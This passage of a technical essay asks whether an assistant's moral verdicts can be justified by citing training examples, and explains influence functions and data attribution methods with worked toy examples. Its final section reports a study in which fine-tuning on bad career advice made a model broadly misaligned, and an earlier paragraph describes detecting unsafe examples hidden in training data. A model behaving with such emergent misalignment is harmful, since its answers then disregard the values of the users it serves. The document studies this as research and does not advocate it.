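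### Four kinds of training example

Scraped web text has the weakest claim to authority. Suppose the conversation about the flatmate's letters came from a forum. The person who wrote the advice had no power to settle the matter for anyone else, and nobody could have relied on the post as a guide to what an assistant would later say. The post may still contain an excellent argument against opening other people's letters, but that argument would support the verdict just as well if the model had never been trained on it.

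A rater's preference between two answers is harder to classify, because developers rarely say what they want raters for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, which gives the designers reason to follow the raters' judgments even when the designers disagree.

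Raters resemble a court that sets binding precedents only if they have authority, and Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has any. A group might have it if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by its choices. The wording of the task helps show what role raters have. Raters asked which answer best fits company policy are extending the designers' views, so their choices have no more authority than the policy does.

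Ratings are evidence of raters' views only if the raters have views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research showing that people readily answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They still expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. But even a stable preference comes without a reason. The rater may have chosen the answer about the diary because it was kinder, or shorter, or the less bad of two poor answers. So when the assistant explains that the daughter had not consented, it is not reporting a reason the rater gave.

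Text that a model writes from a set of principles can get some authority from those principles, which people can read and dispute. As Caputo recounts, Anthropic once asked about a thousand people for suggestions and trained a model on the 75 principles that resulted. That gave the principles a broader public basis, although the majority prevailed where people disagreed. But a conversation written from the principles adds little authority of its own. If a model invented the mother and daughter, no real person was treated that way, so the user can't claim equal treatment with anyone. The model also had to interpret the principle to write the advice. Anthropic researchers who tried the single principle of doing what is good for humanity warned that it left the interpretation to the AI system. An assistant that cites such a conversation comes close to citing itself, and it would do better to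 follow the French courts and cite the principle.

A case decided by a deliberating panel has the strongest claim to a precedent's authority. A representative panel that hears arguments and records its reasons has some standing and pools its members' judgement, and others can challenge what it says. If the developer publishes the decision, users can also rely on it. Caputo criticises one existing design because experts choose which features of a case matter before the public judges it, which excludes people who would have chosen other features. Representation is a problem in any design, since a panel drawn from one country may have no standing with a user in another.

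Even when the panel is good, a model trained on its decision may extend it to a case the panel would have treated differently, such as one about a missing person's diary. A court applying the decision can ask whether its reason still holds in the new case, whereas training turns the decision into small changes to the model's weights.

### The objection from origins

One could object that it doesn't matter where cases come from. Someone can learn from a bully that stealing is wrong, or from a kind grandmother that left-handed people bring bad luck, so the source of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Philosophers call judging a belief by its source alone the genetic fallacy. On this view, the user should ask whether lack of consent is a good reason not to read the messages, and can ignore the diary, the letters and the email.

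The usual reply is that an origin can be evidence when the process behind it is reliable. A theorem named after the Marquis de Condorcet shows how this could work for a panel. If nine people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a probability $p$ of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

When $p$ is 0.6, $P$ is about 0.73, so the panel's verdict is better evidence than any one member's, but when $p$ is 0.4, $P$ is about 0.27, and the panel does worse than its members. Deliberation also means that members' votes are no longer independent, though hearing each other's reasons may help them more than the loss of independence hurts.

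The conclusion therefore depends on $p$, and for moral questions there is no agreed answer key from which to estimate it. People can detect some kinds of unreliability, since a rater who gives opposite answers to the same question must be wrong at least once. But a consistency check will not find a prejudice that raters share and apply consistently.

A legitimate process supports a different conclusion from a reliable one. On Coyne's account, raters with authority directly give designers reasons to act, without first giving them evidence that something is true. A fair and representative panel could therefore give the developer a good reason to have the assistant advise against reading a partner's messages. But that would not show that reading them is wrong, and the user asked whether it is. A court that declares a contract void makes it void, at least until another court reverses the decision,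 but few people think a panel can make an act wrong by voting on it.

The reply therefore succeeds only in part. A reliable process gives the user some evidence for the verdict, though it is uncertain how much, and a legitimate process helps justify the developer's policy. Facts about an example's origin can undermine a citation more effectively than they can support it. If the user learns that the cited example came from a rater who clicked at random, the citation loses whatever weight it had as testimony, though this doesn't weaken the argument from consent.

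### Exact citations that justify nothing

Suppose engineers remove the conversation about the flatmate's letters from the training data and retrain the model, and the probability that it calls the user's plan wrong falls from 90% to 60%. Suppose further tests show that the flatmate's lack of consent was the feature of the conversation that produced this effect. A citation that reported all this would meet the dependence and feature conditions about as well as any citation could.

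Suppose the training data had instead contained a conversation in which a husband was told that he may read his wife's messages, because a wife should have no secrets from her husband. Suppose also that the assistant had learned to give users the same advice for the same reason. The engineers could find an equally large effect and trace it just as exactly to the feature the assistant named. Their measurements would be correct in both cases, but they would not show that consent is a good reason and the husband's supposed right is a bad one.

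## What influence functions calculate and assume

Engineers could test the dependence condition by retraining the model without a cited conversation. The change in the model's output is called the leave-one-out effect. But a developer with a million training conversations would need a million extra training runs to measure the effect of each one. Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to see how much one observation could shift an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into machine learning.

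### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that give the lowest average loss over $n$ examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta)$$

Here $z_i$ is a training example, $L$ is the model's error on it and $J$ is the average loss. Let $\varphi(\theta)$ be the behaviour that needs explaining, such as the probability that the assistant calls reading the messages wrong. If $\theta^*_{-z}$ stands for the weights that training would have produced without example $z$, the leave-one-out effect is

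$$\Delta(z) = \varphi(\theta^*_{-z}) - \varphi(\theta^*)$$

An example is either in the data or out of it, and calculus needs something that varies smoothly. The derivation therefore gives $z$ an adjustable extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) \,\big]$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the model as trained. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the share that $z$ had in the average, which amounts to removing it. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for every value of $\epsilon$

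$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ shows how fast the weights move:

$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The chain rule converts this movement of the weights into a change in $\varphi$, and the step from $0$ to $-1/n$ multiplies it by $-1/n$. The minus signs cancel, which leaves the influence estimate:

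$$\Delta(z) \approx \mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\varphi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term, the gradient of the example's loss, points in the direction in which changing the weights would make the model worse at predicting the example. Training on the example moved the weights the opposite way, so removing it shifts them in this direction. The gradient is large if the model still predicts the example badly and close to zero if the model predicts it almost perfectly.

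The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other examples to a change in the weights. The weights move only slightly in directions where the loss curves steeply, but can move a long way where it is nearly flat.

The gradient of the behaviour, $\nabla\varphi$, picks out the part of the drift that affects the verdict on the phone. Removing a conversation about tax law might move many weights without changing that verdict.

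Here, a negative number means that removing the case would make the model less likely to say "wrong", so the case supported the verdict, while a positive number means that the case counted against it. Koh and Liang instead report the effect of giving an example more weight, which reverses the sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the removal convention but takes the loss on an answer as the behaviour, so supporting examples get positive scores. Anyone who compares the output of two tools without checking their sign conventions could mistake a supporting case for an opposing one.

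Engineers also have to choose $\varphi$. They often use the model's loss on one answer, but Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that this favours training examples that share the answer's wording. They replace the loss with the activity of an internal direction that represents a concept, and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

### Seven cases and a mean

We can check the formula against the truth in a very small model. Suppose the model has seven stored cases, five labelled 1 for "wrong" and two labelled 0 for "acceptable". It has one weight, $\theta$, which is also its output, and its loss on a case with label $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The average loss is lowest when $\theta$ equals the mean of the labels, $5/7 \approx 0.714$. An output above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "wrong".

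Removing one of the 1s leaves four out of six, or 0.667, so the exact effect is $-0.048$. For the estimate, the gradient of the behaviour is 1 because the output is the weight itself, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on a case labelled 1 is $0.714 - 1 = -0.286$. This gives

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{1}{7} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-0.286) = -0.041$$

The table compares exact retraining with the estimate for several removals, adding up the individual estimates where more than one case goes.

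| Cases removed | New score | Exact change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 | 0.667 | −0.048 | −0.041 |
| One 0 | 0.833 | +0.119 | +0.102 |
| Two 1s | 0.600 | −0.114 | −0.082 |
| Three 1s | 0.500 | −0.214 | −0.122 |
| All five 1s | 0.000 | −0.714 | −0.204 |

The estimate is slightly too small even for one case. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, explain why for linear regression, where the exact effect equals the estimate divided by $1 - h$. Here $h$ is the example's leverage, the weight of its own label in the model's prediction for it. In this case $h = 1/7$, and dividing $-0.041$ by $6/7$ gives $-0.048$. Most examples in a large dataset have very little leverage, so the correction is negligible. But an unusual example can have a lot, and Hu and colleagues prove that the formula can then fail to identify the most influential example.

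The two cases labelled 0 have more influence than any case labelled 1, because the model fits them worse and their gradients are larger. A tool that ranked cases by the size of their influence, ignoring the sign, would list first the two cases that went against the verdict.

### A judgment supported many times over

It takes three removals to bring the score down to 0.5. If the dependence condition requires that the verdict would have been different without the cited case, none of the five supporting cases meets it, even though the verdict would be impossible if all five were removed.

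The inversion test has the same flaw when a judge gives two sufficient grounds, since neither ground is necessary. Reversing a case instead of deleting it is closer to what Wambaugh proposed, but it helps only a little. Relabelling one of the 1s as 0 lowers the score to 0.571, three times the effect of deleting it, but the verdict still stands. A second reversal brings the score to 0.429 and changes the verdict. Koh and Liang's method also covers altered examples, so engineers could estimate these effects without retraining.

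Influence functions have one advantage over the inversion test. They can measure a slight change in a model's score, whereas the inversion test shows only whether a court's decision survives the reversal, so each of the five cases gets some credit. But the more cases support a judgment, the weaker each citation looks. With 500 cases labelled 1 and 200 labelled 0, the score is still 0.714, but removing one of the 1s changes it by only $-0.0004$, and it takes 300 such removals to reach 0.5.

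Large language models seem to be in this position much of the time. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. A few sequences had far more influence than most, but the total influence was spread over many sequences. If the assistant had learned respect for privacy from thousands of texts, we would therefore expect the diary conversation to have a low score.

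An assistant could cite a group of cases instead of a single one, but the choice of group can be arbitrary. Removing any three of the five 1s would bring the score to 0.5, and there are ten ways to choose three from five. An assistant that cites one of these sets as the basis of its verdict has no more reason to cite that set than any of the other nine.

The formula also handles groups badly, because it just adds up individual estimates. According to the last row of the table, removing all five 1s would leave a score of about 0.51, still a verdict of "wrong". In fact only the 0s would remain, and the score would be zero. Hu and colleagues show that in linear regression, removing $c$ identical examples has

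$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For three cases with leverage $1/7$ this comes to 4.5 times, not 3. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same tendency in real data. The sums usually ranked groups in roughly the right order but understated how much the model would change. They also prove that this pattern need not hold in general.

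The error goes the other way when engineers add cases. Adding one more 1 would raise the toy model's score by 0.036, and adding two would raise it by 0.063, less than twice as much. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such overlap by adding a term for each pair of examples. The term is positive when two examples push the model in similar directions, so it can distinguish a group of examples that repeat one lesson from a group that teach different things.

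Their correction would not help with the toy model. The influence formula uses two straight-line approximations, one for how the model's weights change as a training example is down-weighted and one for how the behaviour changes with the weights. Heo and colleagues replace the second with a curve. In the toy model the behaviour is the weight itself, so the second approximation is already exact and all the error comes from the first. Basu and colleagues had earlier corrected the first, but Heo and colleagues point out that a neural network's weights may not change smoothly as an example is down-weighted, and that the earlier correction worked less well on such models.

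### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumed that training had reached a true minimum, since it set the slope to zero. It also assumed that the loss curves upwards in every direction around that minimum, because otherwise $H$ has no inverse or describes something other than a minimum. The toy model meets both conditions because its loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point.

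A small change breaks the second assumption. Suppose the model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs their product. It can still give any score it could give before, but now every pair with $ab = 0.714$ is a minimum, including $(1, 0.714)$ and $(2, 0.357)$. Moving along this curve of minima doesn't change the loss, so the loss has zero curvature in that direction, the Hessian can't be inverted and the formula is undefined. Large networks have many such directions, and may also have some in which the loss curves downwards. Developers also usually stop training before the slope reaches zero, either to save computation or because further training would fit the data too closely.

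*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the two usual fixes. Engineers replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the generalised Gauss–Newton, which never has negative curvature for the usual losses. They also apply damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix can be inverted.

Damping lets engineers compute a score, but the score depends partly on $\lambda$. In the two-weight model, a very small $\lambda$ gives nearly the original estimate of $-0.041$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is $-0.031$ if the weights are $(1, 0.714)$ and $-0.036$ if they are $(2, 0.357)$. The same case therefore gets a different score in each of these two models, even though they give identical answers and were trained on the same cases.

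### The quantity that the formula estimates instead

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) investigated why influence estimates often disagree with retraining in neural networks. They split the disagreement into five parts. The first three arise because retraining starts from random weights while the formula describes small movements from the trained ones, because damping keeps the weights close to their trained values, and because training has usually stopped before reaching a minimum. The other two are errors from the formula's straight-line approximation and from solving only roughly for the inverse Hessian. In their experiments, these two errors mattered much less than the first three.

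They concluded that the formula was giving a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They call the quantity it approximates the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If training stopped at weights $\theta^s$, the PBRF finds the new weights

$$\arg\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

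The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, where $D_i$ (a Bregman divergence) measures how far the prediction for example $i$ has moved. The second term rewards the model for getting worse at predicting $z$. The third term, the damping, penalises movement of the weights. So the PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it unlearned one example while keeping its other predictions as they were, rather than what a model trained without that example would be like.

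This can be an improvement when training is unfinished. Suppose the toy model had stopped at 0.6, on its way to 0.714. Engineers remove one of the 1s and continue training until the score settles at 0.667. The rise of 0.067 comes entirely from finishing the training, which would have raised the score even more with all seven cases, but it makes the removed case look as though it counted against the verdict. The undamped PBRF gives 0.533, a fall of 0.067, and the influence formula gives a fall of 0.057, so both correctly identify the case as supporting the verdict.

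Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need exact retraining. That seems right, but saying "This judgment came from the diary conversation" goes further than flagging a bad label, because it is a claim about how the model developed. Suppose the diary was among the first texts that led the model to treat consent as important, and training on thousands of later texts then built on and strengthened that habit. Unlearning the diary now, while holding all other predictions in place, might change almost nothing, even if the model would have developed differently without it.

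Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss important non-linear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of connected parts in a network that carry out a task. They checked their estimates against the PBRF but did not determine how well the PBRF itself captures training.

### One training run among many

Retraining has a problem too. Two runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models. It argues that an attribution method should predict how removing an example changes that distribution.

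This casts doubt on some of the evidence against influence functions. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution very little, and random differences between runs can easily hide the shift. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". In the 700-case version of the toy model, removing one case changed the score by $0.0004$. If scores also varied randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, engineers would need about 5,000 runs with the case and 5,000 without it before the shift was twice its standard error.

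A score based on the average prediction can also miss an example's effect on how much predictions vary between training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small networks on a simple prediction task and found an example whose removal changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Similarly, removing the diary conversation might barely change the average probability of "wrong" but lead some of the retrained assistants to approve of reading the messages. The conversation would then get a low score even though it helped keep the verdict stable.

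The paper also gives influence functions a better theoretical basis. It shows that a more direct calculation, which follows the whole training run, converges to the influence formula as training gets longer, even if the loss has many minima. This result rests on two substantial assumptions, that the step sizes shrink in a particular way and that the run settles into a local minimum fast enough. It also leaves out movement in directions where the loss is flat, although this barely affected predictions in the paper's tests. The result justifies the formula better for models trained for a long time than for models whose developers stopped training early.

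Randomness in training causes practical problems for anyone who wants to cite a case. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions and two other widely used methods give inconsistent scores when the order of the training data changes. An assistant trained on the same conversations in another order might give the same verdict about the phone but cite three different cases.

### Approximating the Hessian

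A model with eight billion weights has a Hessian with $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Practical methods replace it with a smaller approximation. Sindlinger and colleagues compare several of these approximations and explain the drawbacks of each.

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. It scores a training example by how closely the direction of its gradient matches that of the answer's gradient. The method derives from TracIn, which adds up such comparisons at several points during training, but the version that Sindlinger and colleagues describe uses only the final model. It needs by far the least computation of the methods, but it ignores the resistance of the other examples, which can matter a good deal. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian for a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label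 as the test image appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful, although many images with the same label were in fact harmful. A similar error in the phone example would count every conversation ending in "don't read it" as support.

TrackStar estimates the curvature by recording which directions often occur together in the gradients of the training examples and the queries. It then gives less weight to directions that are especially prominent among the queries. If every query began "would it be wrong", this might help to discount the shared phrasing. TrackStar needs only one pass through the training data to build its estimate, but the resulting matrix only loosely approximates the true Hessian, even near a minimum.

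K-FAC follows the mathematics more closely. It treats each layer separately, ignoring how weights in different layers interact. It also assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the error signals that come back to it during training, so it can replace one large table with two small ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while the two small tables have about 34 million between them. EK-FAC, the version Grosse and colleagues used, makes another pass through the data to correct its curvature estimate in each direction. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this correction did not clearly help, and used plain K-FAC for their main experiments.

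Engineers also simplify the calculation in ways that affect what a score means. Sindlinger and colleagues compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, and scale all gradients to the same length so that a few very long ones don't dominate. A scaled score can still rank the diary above the flatmate's letters, but it no longer estimates how much removing either one would lower the probability of "wrong". A user who sees a score of 0.4 beside a case can't conclude that the case changed the probability by 40 percentage points, or by any particular amount.

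Grosse and colleagues also considered only some of the weights in each layer, searched only part of the training data, and studied influence on models after pretraining but before fine-tuning. The last restriction is especially limiting for the phone example because an assistant's value judgments may depend heavily on fine-tuning.

### Following the whole training run

Other methods avoid the assumption of a minimum by following the run step by step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, describe the standard calculation. Suppose the model met example $z$ at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, and engineers want to know what would have happened if that one step had left it out. With $\eta_t$ for the size of step $t$ and $H_t$ for the curvature at that step, the estimated effect on the final model is

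$$\eta_s\,\nabla\varphi(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

This calculation keeps the gradients of the behaviour and of the example's loss, but replaces the inverse Hessian with a product over the later training steps. Each factor is the share of the disturbance that remains after one more step. With a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step preserves 90% of the disturbance, so about 12% remains after twenty steps. In flat directions, nearly all of it remains. Unlike the influence formula, this calculation can therefore give the same conversation a different score depending on when the model was trained on it.

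The full calculation requires retracing every training step, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, a method that needs less computation because it divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stable within each one. It needs only a few saved copies of the model, and a segment can correspond to a stage such as pretraining or fine-tuning. However, it loses the detail of what happened within each segment.

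MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) also differentiates through the training run. Sindlinger and colleagues note that MAGIC and SOURCE could match the leave-one-out effect more closely, but they left both methods out of their comparison because the methods scale poorly to many queries. That is a serious drawback for an assistant meant to cite cases for every answer, since each answer is a new query.

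Methods that follow the training run also introduce errors when their calculations don't match how the model was trained. Most assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps a running record of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW whose estimates were considerably closer to the measured effects. The remaining error came mostly from straight-line approximations. It grew with the step size and the number of steps remaining after the example, so estimates are least reliable for examples from early in training.

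These methods also address a narrower question than the one Mlodozeniec and colleagues pose. The calculation Deng and colleagues describe keeps the order of the examples and every other random choice fixed, so it concerns the particular assistant the user is talking to. That seems the better target for explaining a verdict this assistant has already given. The distribution over many runs is more informative if the user wants to know whether the next version, trained on the same conversations, will treat consent the same way.

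## Retraining experiments on whether cited examples matter

An influence score predicts how a model's behaviour would change if it were trained on different data. Researchers can check this prediction with a retraining test, in which they remove the examples that a method picks, or keep only those, then train again and measure how the behaviour changes.

### Two ways to test a ranking

In the simpler design, researchers rank all the training examples by score, remove the highest-scoring ones and train a new model on the rest. Removing data also means less training, which might change the behaviour on its own, so they compare the new model with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random. Because training is partly random, careful studies also repeat each condition with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. This design tests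 the top examples only as a group. If removing the top thousand weakens a behaviour, several hundred of them may still have had no effect on it.

The other design tests the whole ranking and produces a number called the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out the steps. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, each missing the same share of examples. They train a model on every subset and record its output on a test item. They also predict each output by adding up the scores of the missing examples. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

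$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[\hat f(w_1), \dots, \hat f(w_m)\big],\ \big[f(w_1), \dots, f(w_m)\big]\Big)$$

Here $w_j$ is the $j$-th subset, $f$ is the output of the model trained on it, and $\hat f$ is the prediction. A score of 1 means the predictions put the $m$ models in exactly the right order, and a score of 0 means they are no better than guesses.

The toy model, which outputs the mean of five 1s and two 0s, shows what the score omits. Suppose engineers remove two of the seven cases at random.

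| Cases removed | Predicted change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| Two 1s | −0.082 | −0.114 |
| One of each | +0.061 | +0.086 |
| Two 0s | +0.204 | +0.286 |

Each prediction is 29% too small, but the datamodeling score is still a perfect 1 because the predictions are in the right order. A method can therefore score high by correctly ranking which removals matter more, even if it gets the size of their effects wrong.

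Although the test removes groups, it also bears on single examples. Let $a_i$ be the score of example $i$ and $b_i$ its true effect, and suppose that the effects of removing several examples simply add up. Then for random removed sets $S$ of a fixed size,

$$\operatorname{corr}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\ \sum_{i \in S} b_i\Big) = \operatorname{corr}(a_i, b_i)$$

where the correlation on the right runs over all the training examples. This is exact for the ordinary correlation and roughly true for the rank correlation when the sets are large. So if a method's datamodeling score is close to 1, its scores for single examples should mostly be about right, and if it is 0.2, they have little to do with the examples' real effects. The weak point is the assumption that effects add up, which did not hold in the toy model. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, the paper on a free library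 of attribution tools, state it openly as an assumption behind the methods they provide.

### How accurate the scores are

Early results were discouraging. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the language-model tasks they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behavior.

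Ilyas and Engstrom's 2025 method, MAGIC, did far better by computing the derivative through the whole training run exactly instead of approximating it. They also kept the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed, so random variation between runs did not affect the comparison. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on datasets that each lacked a different random 1% of the examples. MAGIC's datamodeling score was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. On a small image network, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods scored 0.25. MAGIC's predictions got worse as the share of examples removed rose towards 20%, because a straight-line estimate is less accurate further from the original dataset.

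For each output it explains, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. It also works only if the trained model changes smoothly when an example is given slightly more or less weight, and many standard training procedures don't have this property. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary training steps were enough to produce it, but the method then can't account for the examples used in those steps. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single calculation predicts the effect of removing any subset of examples. After running this calculation once, a developer could compare every possible set of three citations for the answer about the phone.

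Quirke and colleagues compared MAGIC with three methods that take less computation on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text. They then retrained it 400 times on different subsets and averaged the results over 50 test passages.

| Method | What it computes | Datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Exact derivative through the training run | 0.983 |
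| SOURCE | Approximate derivative, in a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function on the final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

TrackStar, which came last, is also the method that scales best to very large training sets. Citing a novel or a forum post from an assistant's pretraining data would probably require a similar method, and the scores would be weak evidence about any single text.

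Deng and colleagues tested single examples by leaving one out of the training step that used it, rerunning the remaining steps unchanged and measuring the difference. Then they checked how well their method for AdamW had ranked the examples. The rank correlation was only 0.09 for a small image network trained in large steps, but 0.84 for GPT-2 trained in small ones. For Llama 3.2-1B, the largest model in the study, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.67 and was again higher with smaller steps. They also derived a formula that estimates, without retraining, how far off each score is likely to be. In small image networks, its ranking of the errors correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the true ranking. If that holds for language models, a citation tool could leave out examples whose scores are unreliable.

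Similar wording can also mislead these methods. For the benchmark *DATE-LM*, Cathy Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well various methods found them. When they added conversations in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request, the attribution methods often mistook these refusals for unsafe examples. With an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the detection score of LESS, a method that compares gradients, fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The score of WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. In the phone example, the same error would be to justify telling the user not to read their partner's messages by citing a conversation that tells a husband he may read his wife's. LESS was still useful for cleaning up the data, since retraining without the 30 examples it ranked highest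 made the models safer. But no method did best on every task in the benchmark, and simple measures of similarity often matched or beat attribution.

If several methods picked the same three cases, that would be some reassurance, but *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, by Loris Schoenegger and Benjamin Roth, suggests that they usually would not. The study compared 12 methods across seven base models and five tasks. The methods came from four families, which rely respectively on gradients, the model's internal states, general-purpose text embeddings and overlapping words. Rankings from different families had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently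 above 75% only within a family, and across families it passed 65% only between word overlap and text embeddings.

Several methods oddly grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, apparently because neither kind of text carries out a task. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to see which family of methods was right. But the families can't all be right about what influenced a given output, so the three cases a user sees may depend more on the developer's choice of method than on how the model came to make the judgment.

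### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied retraining tests to a behaviour that involves values. They studied emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Earlier work had treated the bad examples as interchangeable, and they wanted to know whether some contribute more than others.

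In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an openly published model, on 5,900 conversations in which an assistant gives bad career advice. They then asked the model 44 questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out a pan of burning oil. It answered each question ten times, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 9 for agreement with human values. Scores below 3 counted as misaligned. The grader rated more than 95% of the answers as aligned before the fine-tuning and about 45% as misaligned afterwards.

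The researchers used EK-FAC to score each conversation by how much it favoured the misaligned answers over the aligned ones. They removed a fifth of the conversations, about 1,180, and retrained the model. Each condition had 12 runs, with four sets of starting weights and three data orders.

| Fifth of the conversations removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | Almost unchanged |
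| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The figure rose to almost 55% even though the model had seen fewer bad examples, probably because the remaining conversations were, on average, the more potent ones. Shorter training doesn't explain the difference, since the results barely changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining data to keep the amount of training constant.

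They also trained models on only 5% of the conversations, and the misalignment rate could be as high as 60% or as low as 20%, depending on which conversations they chose. They then sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential, with a fairly regular gradient in between. This is stronger evidence for the ranking than the removals are, because a method that recognised only the extreme cases would not have produced the gradient. However, models trained only on the least influential conversations still became misaligned. Part of the difference may also reflect how well each group taught bad career advice, since training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad career advice from about 95% to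 just under 80%.

The scores were fairly stable between runs. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, which is enough for choosing a fifth of the data but not for choosing three conversations. If the scores follow a bell curve, two rankings of 5,900 conversations that correlate at 0.8 will on average share fewer than one of their top three.

Scores from different models agreed much less. On a similar set of bad advice about cars, most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On careers and education some correlations were negative, so conversations that mattered more for one model tended to matter less for the other. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models generally had a smaller effect than using OLMo's own scores. A training conversation may therefore be important to one model and nearly irrelevant to another, unlike a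 legal precedent, which binds every court below the one that set it.

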